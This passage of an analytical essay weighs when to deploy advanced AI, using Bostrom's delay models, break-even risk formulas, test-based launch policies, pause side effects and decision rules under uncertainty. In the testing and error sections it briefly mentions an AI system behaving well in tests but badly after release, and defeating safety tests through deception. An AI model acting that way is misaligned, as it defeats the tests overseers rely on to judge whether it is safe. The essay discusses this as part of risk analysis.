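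Existing people have little reason to care which of these waits is right, because launching immediately at a risk of 20% gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years and choosing the best moment adds less than one year. A reader of Bostrom's paper calculated how long people could wait if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. The wait grows from 8 months to 11 years, by which time the deployment risk has fallen to about 6%, and people can still expect to live for about 1,000 years. If they waited the full 30 years, over half of them would die first and their average life expectancy would fall to about 675 years. The two ethical views therefore conflict much less over a 10-year delay than over a 30-year one.

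This assumes that a successful launch nearly eliminates death. If it raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 50, the break-even risk would be 4%, and people now alive should wait 16 years for a 20% risk to fall to that level.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom's tables cover many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. The selection below shows the wait that maximises existing people's life expectancy, and the best wait if they discount future years by 3% a year.

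| Yearly fall in deployment risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 50%, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Without discounting, the longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress. If safety improves very slowly, people die faster than the odds get better, and if it improves very quickly, the safety work is soon finished. The same reader noticed that one cell of Bostrom's original table is wrong. For a system with a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the wait should be 31 years, not 14.

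Discounting lengthens the wait because the discount rate ρ joins the denominator and so lowers the break-even risk:

break-even risk = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + λ)

At a discount rate of 3%, Bostrom's break-even risk falls from 18.6% to 15%, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from 8 months to 2.6 years. Some of the longer waits should not be taken literally. For a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 0.1% a year, the recommended wait is 142 years. By then 97% of people now alive would be dead, so for people alive today the wait is almost the same as never launching.

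Better living conditions after the launch have the opposite effect. If each year is then worth twice as much as a year now, people who discount at 3% should launch immediately at a risk of 20%. But however good life becomes, the break-even risk cannot exceed (m₀ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ + λ), which is 34% in this example. This limit exists because people can wait for better odds, and a larger prize makes each improvement in those odds more valuable. If they had to choose between launching now and never launching, an infinitely valuable success would justify any risk short of certain death.

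The wait also gets longer if each extra year of life is worth slightly less than the one before, as in Bostrom's mild curve. With a discount rate of 3% and life twice as good after the launch, this lengthens the wait from zero to 1.1 years for a starting risk of 20%, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years for a starting risk of 50%. The risk people accept at launch depends mostly on how quickly safety improves. If it improves at 10% a year, they launch when the risk is about 21%, whether it started at 50% or 95%. At 50% a year, they wait until the risk is about 4%, and at 90% a year until it is 1.3%.

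A regulator who based a risk threshold on these models would therefore need to estimate the speed of safety research at least as accurately as the danger of the system.

### Safety progress once the system exists

Researchers can learn things from a finished system that they cannot learn from its predecessors. They can examine how it works, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom therefore models a period before the system exists, followed by a deliberate pause before its release. In his first scenario, the system is already available, and its deployment risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years, then by less than a quarter of what is left over the next five.

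The best pause for existing people usually ends when one of these periods ends. It lasts 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. If the starting risk is 1%, launching immediately is best for them.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker also speed up the work that comes before the pause, and he summarises the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system is five years away and the risk is 20%, the best plan for existing people is to get the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and then launch it, 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would.

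The advice depends on numbers that Bostrom chose for illustration. It also assumes that rushing to build the system does not make the pause less effective, although a developer that has raced may have fewer safety researchers and understand its system less well. And the advice holds only for existing people. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting keeps improving humanity's chance of survival until the deployment risk falls to about 5%, even when safety progress has slowed to 2% a year. In Bostrom's scenario, a system that starts at 20% risk would take about 33 years to reach that level, compared with the 1.3 years he recommends.

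The best length for a pause also depends on how dangerous ordinary life becomes in the meantime. Systems just short of superintelligence might help people make bioweapons or start wars. If the death rate doubled, the best pause for a starting risk of 20% would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months. If medicine instead cut the death rate before the launch to the level expected after it, the best pause for a risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Bostrom considers a sudden rise in the death rate more likely than a sudden fall, because new treatments need long trials before they can save many lives.

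### Tests and option value

In the models so far, developers know how dangerous the system is, but in Bostrom's testing model they do not. When the system first becomes available, its deployment risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut its risk by another fifth. The chance that it fails a test equals its current deployment risk, so more dangerous systems fail more often.

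After each test, the developer updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to the risk levels that make the result most likely. The average risk estimate starts at 50%. If the developer ran a test immediately, a pass would lower the estimate to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%.

The developer needs a policy that bases the launch on test results rather than a fixed date. In the first scenario, a system with a true initial risk of 1% launches after 1.4 years on average, and one with a risk of 99% launches after 8.9 years. Compared with the best fixed date, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, where safety progress stays faster for longer, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%.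 Existing people are better off with testing in both scenarios, so a good testing policy need not make launches later or safer on average.

Real tests are unlikely to be this informative. A system that behaved well in tests but badly after release would pass every time, and each pass would make its developer more confident. Bostrom notes that tests are valuable only if decision-makers let the results affect what they do.

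Option value is the benefit of being able to respond to new information. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that it is a reason to hold off on irreversible choices. Engineers who leave a valley alone this year can still dam it next year, but they cannot restore it after flooding it. If they compare average costs and benefits without considering what they might learn in the meantime, building now looks better than it is.

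The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a system has a deployment risk of either 1% or 39%, with equal probability, and a one-year test would show which. If the risk is 39%, developers could reduce it to 1% with ten more years of work. With Bostrom's death rates, existing people can expect the following:

| Policy | Life expectancy |
|---|---|
| Launch now, at an average risk of 20% | 1,120 years |
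| Wait 11 years, whatever the system is like | 1,062 years |
| Test for a year, then launch or redesign | 1,208 years |

Delaying for one year to test the system is better than launching now, which is better than delaying for 11 years regardless of the result. If redesign were impossible, the test would have no option value because its result could not change the decision. On these assumptions, existing people should launch at a risk of 39% rather than never launch.

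Irreversibility is usually an argument for caution, since a developer can end a delay at any time but nobody can reverse human extinction. But the 62 million people who die in each year of delay are also lost for good, so on the person-affecting view, the developer has to compare the sizes of two irreversible losses. The argument is much stronger on the impersonal view, because humanity can survive the deaths of individuals and go on to make better decisions. It also assumes that the delay can be reversed, and a ban might prove impossible to repeal.

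### When speed lowers the total risk

Binder's worked examples use a constant background hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let the hazard depend on the level of technology. They conclude that concern for humanity's long-term survival is typically a reason to speed up technological development.

Their basic argument is that people should not linger at a dangerous stage. The total risk X is the sum, over all levels of technology, of the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

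X = ∫ δ(A) / (speed at A) dA

where A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly hazard of existential catastrophe at that level, and the chance of survival is e^(−X). Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a hazard of 0.2% a year before it reaches safety. If this takes 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5%. At twice the speed it takes 25 years, and the chance is 4.9%. If no safe stage ever comes, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster does no harm to long-term survival. Standing still is fatal in the long run, because it makes the present hazard permanent.

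Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect a safe stage. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard can therefore rise and then fall, even if every new technology is more dangerous than the last. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

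Concern for existing people usually favours speed, while concern for future generations favours caution, as in Bostrom's work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model reverses this pattern. In it, concern for the short term can justify slowing down, because faster development exposes people now alive to dangerous technologies and much of the resulting safety benefits their descendants. The model also leaves out deaths from ageing and disease, which give existing people a reason to favour speed in Bostrom's work.

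The result applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, and faster progress in AI alone would not meet that condition. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard grows with technology but safety measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on it. Speeding up technology can then turn a good chance of survival into certain catastrophe. Binder and Bostrom's models likewise assume that safety improves with time. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore over whether safety research needs more years or more advanced technology.

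The result also concerns state risk, whereas much of the danger of launching a superintelligent system is transition risk. If the hazard is proportional to the speed of development, going faster leaves the total risk unchanged, because the same dangerous steps happen sooner. If the hazard grows with the square of the speed, as it might when developers have no time to learn from one step before taking the next, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. Better safety policy could offset some of that increase. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. That is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it is little help in deciding whether to delay one dangerous launch by a few years.

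Critics also doubt that wealth will make people safer. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier version of the model tied risk to consumption, when technology is the more plausible source of the worst dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this objection doesn't defeat their newer model, because it makes the hazard depend directly on technology. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raised the harder problem that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could keep the hazard from falling.

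### Whether waiting produces safety

The rate λ determines most of these results, but nobody has measured it, and the 10% a year in the examples is an assumption. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that no one knows how much safety research reduces the hazard of catastrophe, so a regulator has to write rules without knowing whether a short delay would be enough.

Gan models a company that divides its computing power between customers, research to make its AI more capable, and safety research. The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. If the company moves at full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly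 lose control of AI.

Suppose a regulator wants to limit this danger to about 1% a month and allows a delay of up to a year. Without better safety methods, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. That fits within the 30 months available, but development also needs some of the computing power. If safety research were only a quarter as productive, the work would take almost six years.

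In Gan's scenario, the risk halves every 2.9 months, a fall of about 94% a year, compared with 2% in Bostrom's slowest phase. These rates describe different situations, and Gan's applies only when a company puts everything into safety. Still, the threshold is very uncertain because it depends so heavily on the rate of progress. In the formula for existing people, the break-even risk is 54% if AI risk falls by 2% a year and 0.8% if it falls by 94%.

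What people do during the delay matters as much as its length. Slowing development without doing more safety research spreads the same dangerous steps over more months, during which existing systems can also cause harm. A pause stops the dangerous steps for a while, but if the company uses all its computing power to serve customers, it learns nothing about safety. Gan's more promising plan is to do safety research first and then develop the system at the usual pace. Because the company's computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, it can start a year late and follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, using much of the rest for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to meet both limits, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from the company's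 services over five years.

That reduction is far larger than the cost to customers, but it depends on an assumption about productivity that can't be tested with the model. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks safety researchers can get much more done with current AI models than with earlier ones. Gan considers this view a reason for optimism, but not an estimate that a regulator can rely on. If Amodei is right, the case for waiting is also more complicated, because safety research depends partly on having more capable AI.

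A wrong estimate of λ can also lead a developer to delay repeatedly. Suppose a developer expects a 50% risk to fall by 10% a year, and so plans to wait 9.4 years. If the research achieves nothing, the risk will still be 50% then, and a developer that has not changed its expectations will plan to wait another 9.4 years. A plan for waiting should therefore include a way to measure progress and a date by which to reconsider.

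### How a pause can backfire

The formulas assume that a decision-maker can choose the launch date. In practice, a delay requires company decisions, laws or treaties, which have other effects. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond postponing the benefits of AI. The table groups them by which part of the calculation they would change.

| Effect | How it could happen |
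|---|---|
| Less safety gained from waiting | A pause comes too early, and people refuse a later one that would have been useful. |
| | Badly designed rules replace real safety work with paperwork. |
| | Development moves underground, or to less careful developers and less cooperative countries. |
| | An exemption for national security moves the work into the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety research. |
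| | Nobody heeds the warnings, no catastrophe follows, and people stop listening to those who gave them. |
| | Campaigners become extreme or violent, and AI becomes too divisive for sensible policy. |
| | AI companies unite against the campaign and push safety researchers aside. |
| More danger during the wait | People remain exposed for longer to existing AI and to other threats that better AI could have reduced. |
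| | The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic importance and intensifies competition between countries. |
| | Countries cheat on an agreement, or accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict. |
| | A recession makes people more pessimistic and more hostile to one another. |
| A more dangerous launch afterwards | Hardware and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends. |
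| Lasting harm | The system for enforcing the pause leads towards totalitarian government. |
| | A temporary pause turns into a permanent ban. |

Bostrom gives no probabilities for the items on his list, so its length is not evidence that a pause would do more harm than good. A reader replied that many of the items describe failed pauses, and that a successful pause would also stop progress in algorithms and hardware. This is fair, but people who propose a pause cannot be sure it would succeed. Bostrom adds that even a failed campaign for a pause might increase funding for safety research.

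The side effects also depend on who pauses. Bostrom thinks the least risky pause is one in which a leading developer uses its head start for extra safety work, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But it may be too short to help, since he estimates that any current lead is a few months. Government moratoriums and international bans could last longer, but they are harder to design and more likely to become permanent.

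A pause could become permanent without anyone intending it, because the people in charge may always prefer to put off a frightening decision a little longer. If they are usually not very old or very ill, they personally lose little by waiting, and their successors may feel the same.

The benefits of a pause can be weighed against the chance that it becomes a permanent ban. With a starting risk of 20%, safety progress of 10% a year and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, a five-year pause raises humanity's chance of surviving from 80% to 87%. If a permanent ban would be as bad as extinction, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of its becoming permanent is below about 8.5%. A less pessimistic assumption would allow a higher chance, since people could repeal a ban or find other ways to become safe. On Bostrom's assumptions, the same pause lowers the life expectancy of people now alive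 from 1,120 years to about 1,090, even if it ends on time.

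## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

The formulas for a break-even risk depend on probabilities that nobody can measure well. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give only a very broad plausible range, and Ziosi and colleagues see no stable scientific consensus on the most advanced AI because it changes so fast. A developer with a break-even risk of 1% would go ahead with a launch if it were as risky as the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament thought AI was (0.4%), but not if it were as risky as the experts thought (3%).

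In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. In *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds a case in between, where people know only that a probability lies within some range. Comparing that range with the break-even risk often settles the decision. If experts agree only that a launch has a 1% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a developer with a break-even risk of 15% can go ahead and one with a break-even risk of 0.5% cannot. The decision is hard when the break-even risk falls inside the range, or when nobody can give a range. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10% or 60%.

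### Worst cases and regrets

Decision theorists have proposed rules that use no probabilities. Someone who follows *maximin* picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Someone who follows *minimax regret* works out how far each option could fall short of the best choice in the same circumstances, and picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall.

Suppose a developer can deploy a system or wait. The system may be safe, it may be unsafe and cause a catastrophe if deployed, or it may be safe and the only way to prevent a coming outside catastrophe, such as a pandemic. A successful deployment is worth 10 and either catastrophe is worth −100.

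| | System safe | System unsafe | System safe, outside catastrophe coming | Worst result or largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of deploying | 10 | −100 | 10 | −100 |
| Result of waiting | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Regret from deploying | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Regret from waiting | 10 | 0 | 110 | 110 |

Maximin gives a tie, because both options can end in catastrophe. Minimax regret slightly favours deploying, which has a maximum regret of 100, compared with 110 for waiting. The difference of 10 is the system's ordinary benefit, which the developer would also miss by waiting.

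If the developer leaves the outside catastrophe off the list, the worst result of waiting is 0 and the largest regret is 10, so both rules favour waiting. If she leaves off the unsafe system instead, both favour deploying. The recommendation therefore depends on which dangers she lists. Even if she claims to use no probabilities, she has already judged some dangers likely enough to include and others too unlikely.

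The outside catastrophe matters much less in a calculation that uses probabilities than under minimax regret, where it is enough to reverse the decision. In this example, raising the chance of the catastrophe from zero to 0.25% would raise the break-even risk only from 9.1% to 9.3%.

The tie under maximin also depends on treating the two catastrophes as equally bad. If the outside catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity and counted as −10, while an unsafe system would kill everyone, both rules would favour waiting. Superforecasters thought other dangers were much more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to end it, so this version is closer to their view. But a few of them might still consider extinction by nuclear war possible, which would bring back the tie.

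Another way to avoid estimating probabilities is to treat every situation on the list as equally likely. Deploying then averages −27 and waiting −33. But if the developer splits "system unsafe" into "criminals misuse it" and "humans lose control of it", the averages become −45 and −25, and waiting has the better average. Sunstein calls the assumption of equal probabilities essentially arbitrary. Maximin and minimax regret don't have this particular fault, because listing the same danger twice changes neither the worst result nor the largest regret.

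The two rules can also conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The lake might recover only with the treatment, recover without it, or die either way. The lake's death counts as −12, and the treatment's harm to land animals counts as −5. The worst outcome is that people treat the lake and it still dies, for a total of −17, so the maximin choice is to leave it alone. But the largest regret from treating it is 5, compared with 7 from leaving it alone, so minimax regret favors treatment. Hansson considers maximin the properly cautious rule. Chisholm and Clarke, who defend minimax regret, like that it gives some weight to forgone benefits. For the same reason, it suits people who worry about the harm from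 withholding AI.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) shows how to be cautious in a less extreme way, by giving the worst cases more weight but not all of it. One simple method starts with the value of an option's worst result and adds the possible improvement multiplied by the square of that improvement's probability. With a 0.25% chance of an outside catastrophe, this lowers the break-even risk in the table from 9.3% to 4.9%. A developer who uses this method still needs probabilities, but she can be openly cautious about extinction without pretending to know nothing about how likely it is.

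Finding another option can matter more than choosing the right decision rule. Suppose the developer could release the system only to vaccine researchers, with results of 5 if it is safe, −20 if it is unsafe and −30 if the outside catastrophe comes. This limited release has a worst result of −30 and a largest regret of 40, so it is the best option by a wide margin under both rules.

### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

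In environmental law, the precautionary principle covers uncertain dangers. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A stronger version came from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. Under that version, precautions should be taken whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and the burden of proof falls on those who want to go ahead. Applied to AI, the stronger version would require developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it.

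Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts the weaker version of the precautionary principle but attacks the stronger one for "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all". His examples include slow drug approval and bans on nuclear power, which carry their own dangers. The cost of regulation can also lead to deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates that society loses one life for every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory cost, so a $200 million rule might cause as many as 30 deaths. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind.

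The argument from inaction applies this objection to AI. A regulator who followed the strong principle literally would have to forbid releasing a powerful system, because it might cause a catastrophe, and also forbid withholding it, because it might be needed to stop a pandemic. The objection shows that the principle cannot settle the question, but it does not support releasing the system, which the principle also forbids.

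Sunstein is slightly unfair to the Wingspread statement, because he quotes it without the sentence that requires people to examine "the full range of alternatives, including no action". The drafters evidently expected some comparison of options, although they didn't explain how to choose when every option carries a serious risk.

### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue worst-case reasoning in 2006 by limiting when it applies. Building on the work of John Rawls, he recommended maximin only under four conditions:

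1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The decision-makers care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

AI meets the first condition fairly well, although most people would accept that the risk lies within some range. Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and enough specialists take it seriously for it to count as realistic. The condition about gains is much harder to meet. A person who expects AI to add a few years to life might regard that gain as trivial next to the survival of humanity, but someone who expects AI to let them live for 1,400 years would not.

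The cautious option also has to guarantee an acceptable minimum. In the table, waiting guarantees this only if no outside catastrophe is coming. Gardiner's rule therefore supports withholding AI only for people who already believe that withholding it is safe and gives up little, and those who make the argument from inaction deny both claims.

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, makes the related complaint that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When a precaution has almost no downside and is certain to prevent disaster, nearly every decision rule recommends it, so agreement about such cases doesn't help with harder ones. Sunstein adds that some of the examples look mistaken in hindsight. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops met his conditions, and the philosopher Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power.

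Sunstein has moved somewhat closer to Gardiner's view. In 2024 he still warned that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and that a society facing 10 or 20 unmeasurable hazards could spend everything it had on the first few. But he concluded that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he included AI among his examples. He wrote, "And if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it." He thinks maximin makes most sense when the worst case under one option is much worse than under the other and caution doesn't sacrifice too much. AI could meet that test for someone who regards extinction by AI as far worse than anything likely to happen during a delay, but not for someone who fears an engineered pandemic just as much.

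### Steel's test of consistency

Steel's reply to Sunstein addresses precautions that are themselves dangerous. He first rejects the obvious fix of ignoring any threat with too little evidence behind it. This helps only if there is also too little evidence that the precaution would cause harm, and often there is enough.

Steel then proposes a principle with three parts. First, uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. Second, any particular rule must state how bad a harm it covers, how much evidence it requires and what precaution it recommends. Third, the precaution must be proportionate, by which Steel means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the same rule does not also forbid it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

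A rule for AI could forbid any action with more than a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10% over the next century, so on his figures the rule would forbid deployment. If AI could halve the existential risk from other causes, a five-year delay would add about 0.2 percentage points to that risk, which the rule would allow. A century-long ban would add almost four points, so the rule would forbid it too. The superforecasters' lower estimates give the same pattern if the limit is 0.1%. On those estimates, the risk is 0.4% from AI, 0.02% from a five-year delay and about 0.4% from a century-long ban, so only the delay is within the limit.

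Steel's test can therefore support a temporary delay but not a permanent ban. This result holds even though Ord and the superforecasters disagree widely about the size of the danger, because the test requires only knowing which risks are above a limit and which are below it. But if the rule covers any action likely to lead to more than ten million deaths, the result depends on the length of the delay. If AI would prevent a tenth of ordinary deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about six million deaths and pass, while a five-year delay would lead to 31 million and fail.

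The efficiency requirement also counts against long delays. If releasing a system gradually, or only to certain users, would be as safe as withholding it from everyone, Steel's principle would require the developer to release it that way.

Steel also defends caution with historical evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that late responses to early warnings had repeatedly caused serious and lasting harm, while supposed cases of excessive caution were often much milder. In many of those cases governments had not regulated at all, and in others the measures were limited and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. These findings are a useful corrective to lists of regulatory blunders, but Germany's nuclear phase-out was neither mild nor easy to reverse.

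### Several catastrophes at once

Even people who know the probabilities perfectly can choose badly if they consider one danger at a time. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, give an example in which two catastrophes are certain to happen unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption, now and later. Preventing each one passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, because people would be willing to give up as much as 40% to prevent it.

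Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, which corresponds to γ = 2 in Jones's model. Total welfare is the sum over the two periods, and values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society should prevent one catastrophe and accept the other, even though each is worth preventing on its own. After people give up 35% of their consumption to prevent the first, another large sacrifice is more painful. They would give up only 33% of what is left to prevent the second, which is less than preventing it would cost.

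Starting with the most serious danger doesn't always work either. In another example by Martin and Pindyck, people would give up half their consumption to prevent one catastrophe, and preventing it would cost a third. They would give up three-eighths to prevent each of two smaller catastrophes, and preventing each would cost a fifth. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the largest, for a score of 1.33. Preventing all three scores 1.37, but the best plan is to prevent only the two smaller ones, which scores 1.41.

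The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which γ measures. Martin and Pindyck use rough numbers for seven dangers, none of them AI. If γ is 2, they find that society should prevent five and leave out earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. If γ is 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. They describe their estimates as speculative and largely illustrative.

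For AI, this supports the claim that a threshold cannot be set by looking at the system alone. If giving up AI makes a country much poorer, it has less to spend on preventing pandemics. The value of an AI system that prevents pandemics also depends on whether governments would otherwise prevent them by cheaper means. But the interaction matters only when the sacrifices are large or numerous. Martin and Pindyck accept that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for a few small projects, and a short delay to one AI system might count as one.

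Their catastrophes also leave survivors who go on consuming, unlike extinction. In their model, other dangers make people willing to pay more to prevent a given catastrophe (40% of consumption instead of 33% in the first example). But other dangers reduce the benefit of removing any one extinction risk. Removing a 10% risk from AI raises humanity's chance of survival by ten percentage points if there are no other dangers, but by only five if there is also a 50% chance that something else kills everyone. With other dangers at 7%, as in Ord's estimates, the gain is 9.3 points. For extinction, then, treating AI separately from other independent dangers causes only a small error, although one still has to count any danger that AI would reduce.

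### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A developer might hope to avoid these difficulties by showing that the deployment risk is extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a number deserves suspicion. An analysis gives the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound, but the argument may contain a mistake. The full probability is

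P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

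Errors of this kind are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best journals. In 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

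Particle colliders provide a closer parallel. Before an American collider opened, physicists put the yearly chance that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter" at less than two in a billion. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it contained a mistake. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument did contain a mistake. It used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although people would observe that survival however lucky it had been. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion, so the mistake had not hidden any danger, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

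*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at Europe's Large Hadron Collider. No human argument is reliable enough for such a small number to mean much.

Suppose a developer's analysis puts the risk of catastrophe from deploying an AI system at one in a million. If the analysis has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 5% if it were, the overall risk is about 1 in 2,000. A developer can reduce this problem by using independent arguments, as physicists did for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that such black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1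 in 10,000. Two safety tests don't provide that protection if a system could defeat both with the same deception.

The possibility of error affects both sides of the comparison, but not always equally. Proportionally, it raises very small estimates the most, because the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. It hardly changes moderate estimates. If deployment is estimated to carry a 3% risk, and there is a 1% chance that the estimate is wrong and the true risk is 10%, accounting for that chance raises the estimate only to 3.07%. If a five-year delay is estimated to add 0.02% to the risk of extinction, and there is a 1% chance that the true figure is 5%, the estimate rises to 0.07%, more than three times as high.

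Based on the tournament's figures, correcting for error should raise the estimated danger of waiting proportionally more than the estimated danger of deploying. It would not close the gap in this example, since 0.07% is still far below 3%.

Very high estimates, by contrast, fall when we allow for the chance of a mistake. If someone is 99% sure that AI will end ageing, allowing for error can lower that confidence a great deal but raise it by at most one percentage point. The case for accepting a large risk of extinction often depends on such confident hopes, so lowering them favours caution.

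### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If a catastrophe is bad enough, even a tiny probability of it can dominate an expected-value calculation. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary mugger who promises an enormous reward or threatens an enormous harm to get money from a victim who thinks the story is almost certainly false.

If the future could contain a thousand trillion people, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to a million expected lives lost. A campaigner could use this to oppose the release of almost any AI system. A developer could reply that its system has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, so withholding it would also lose a million expected lives. If both probabilities are guesses, nobody can say which is larger, and multiplying them by the size of the future only makes them seem more important. Counting only people alive today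 makes the problem much smaller, since a one-in-a-billion chance then amounts to eight expected deaths.

Ord and colleagues faced a similar objection, that their reasoning might seem to forbid dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They answered that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to cause such a disaster, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two remote possibilities cancel out. The same answer works for far-fetched stories about AI, but not for engineered pathogens or loss of control, because people can describe how these might happen and there is no reason to expect deploying and waiting to be equally dangerous.

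*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a large enough possible disaster deserves attention even at a low probability. It also replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny, which is correct for deployment, since even the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 1 in 260. The paper further argues that people cannot avoid using rough probabilities when doing nothing is just one of the options. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* also had to judge the risk without large statistical trials.

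The reply is weaker for some claims about waiting. A five-year delay adds only about a 3 in a million risk of natural extinction, even if AI would halve the danger. Someone could make the delay look terrible by multiplying that figure by trillions of future lives, but they would have to do the same with the much larger risk from AI.

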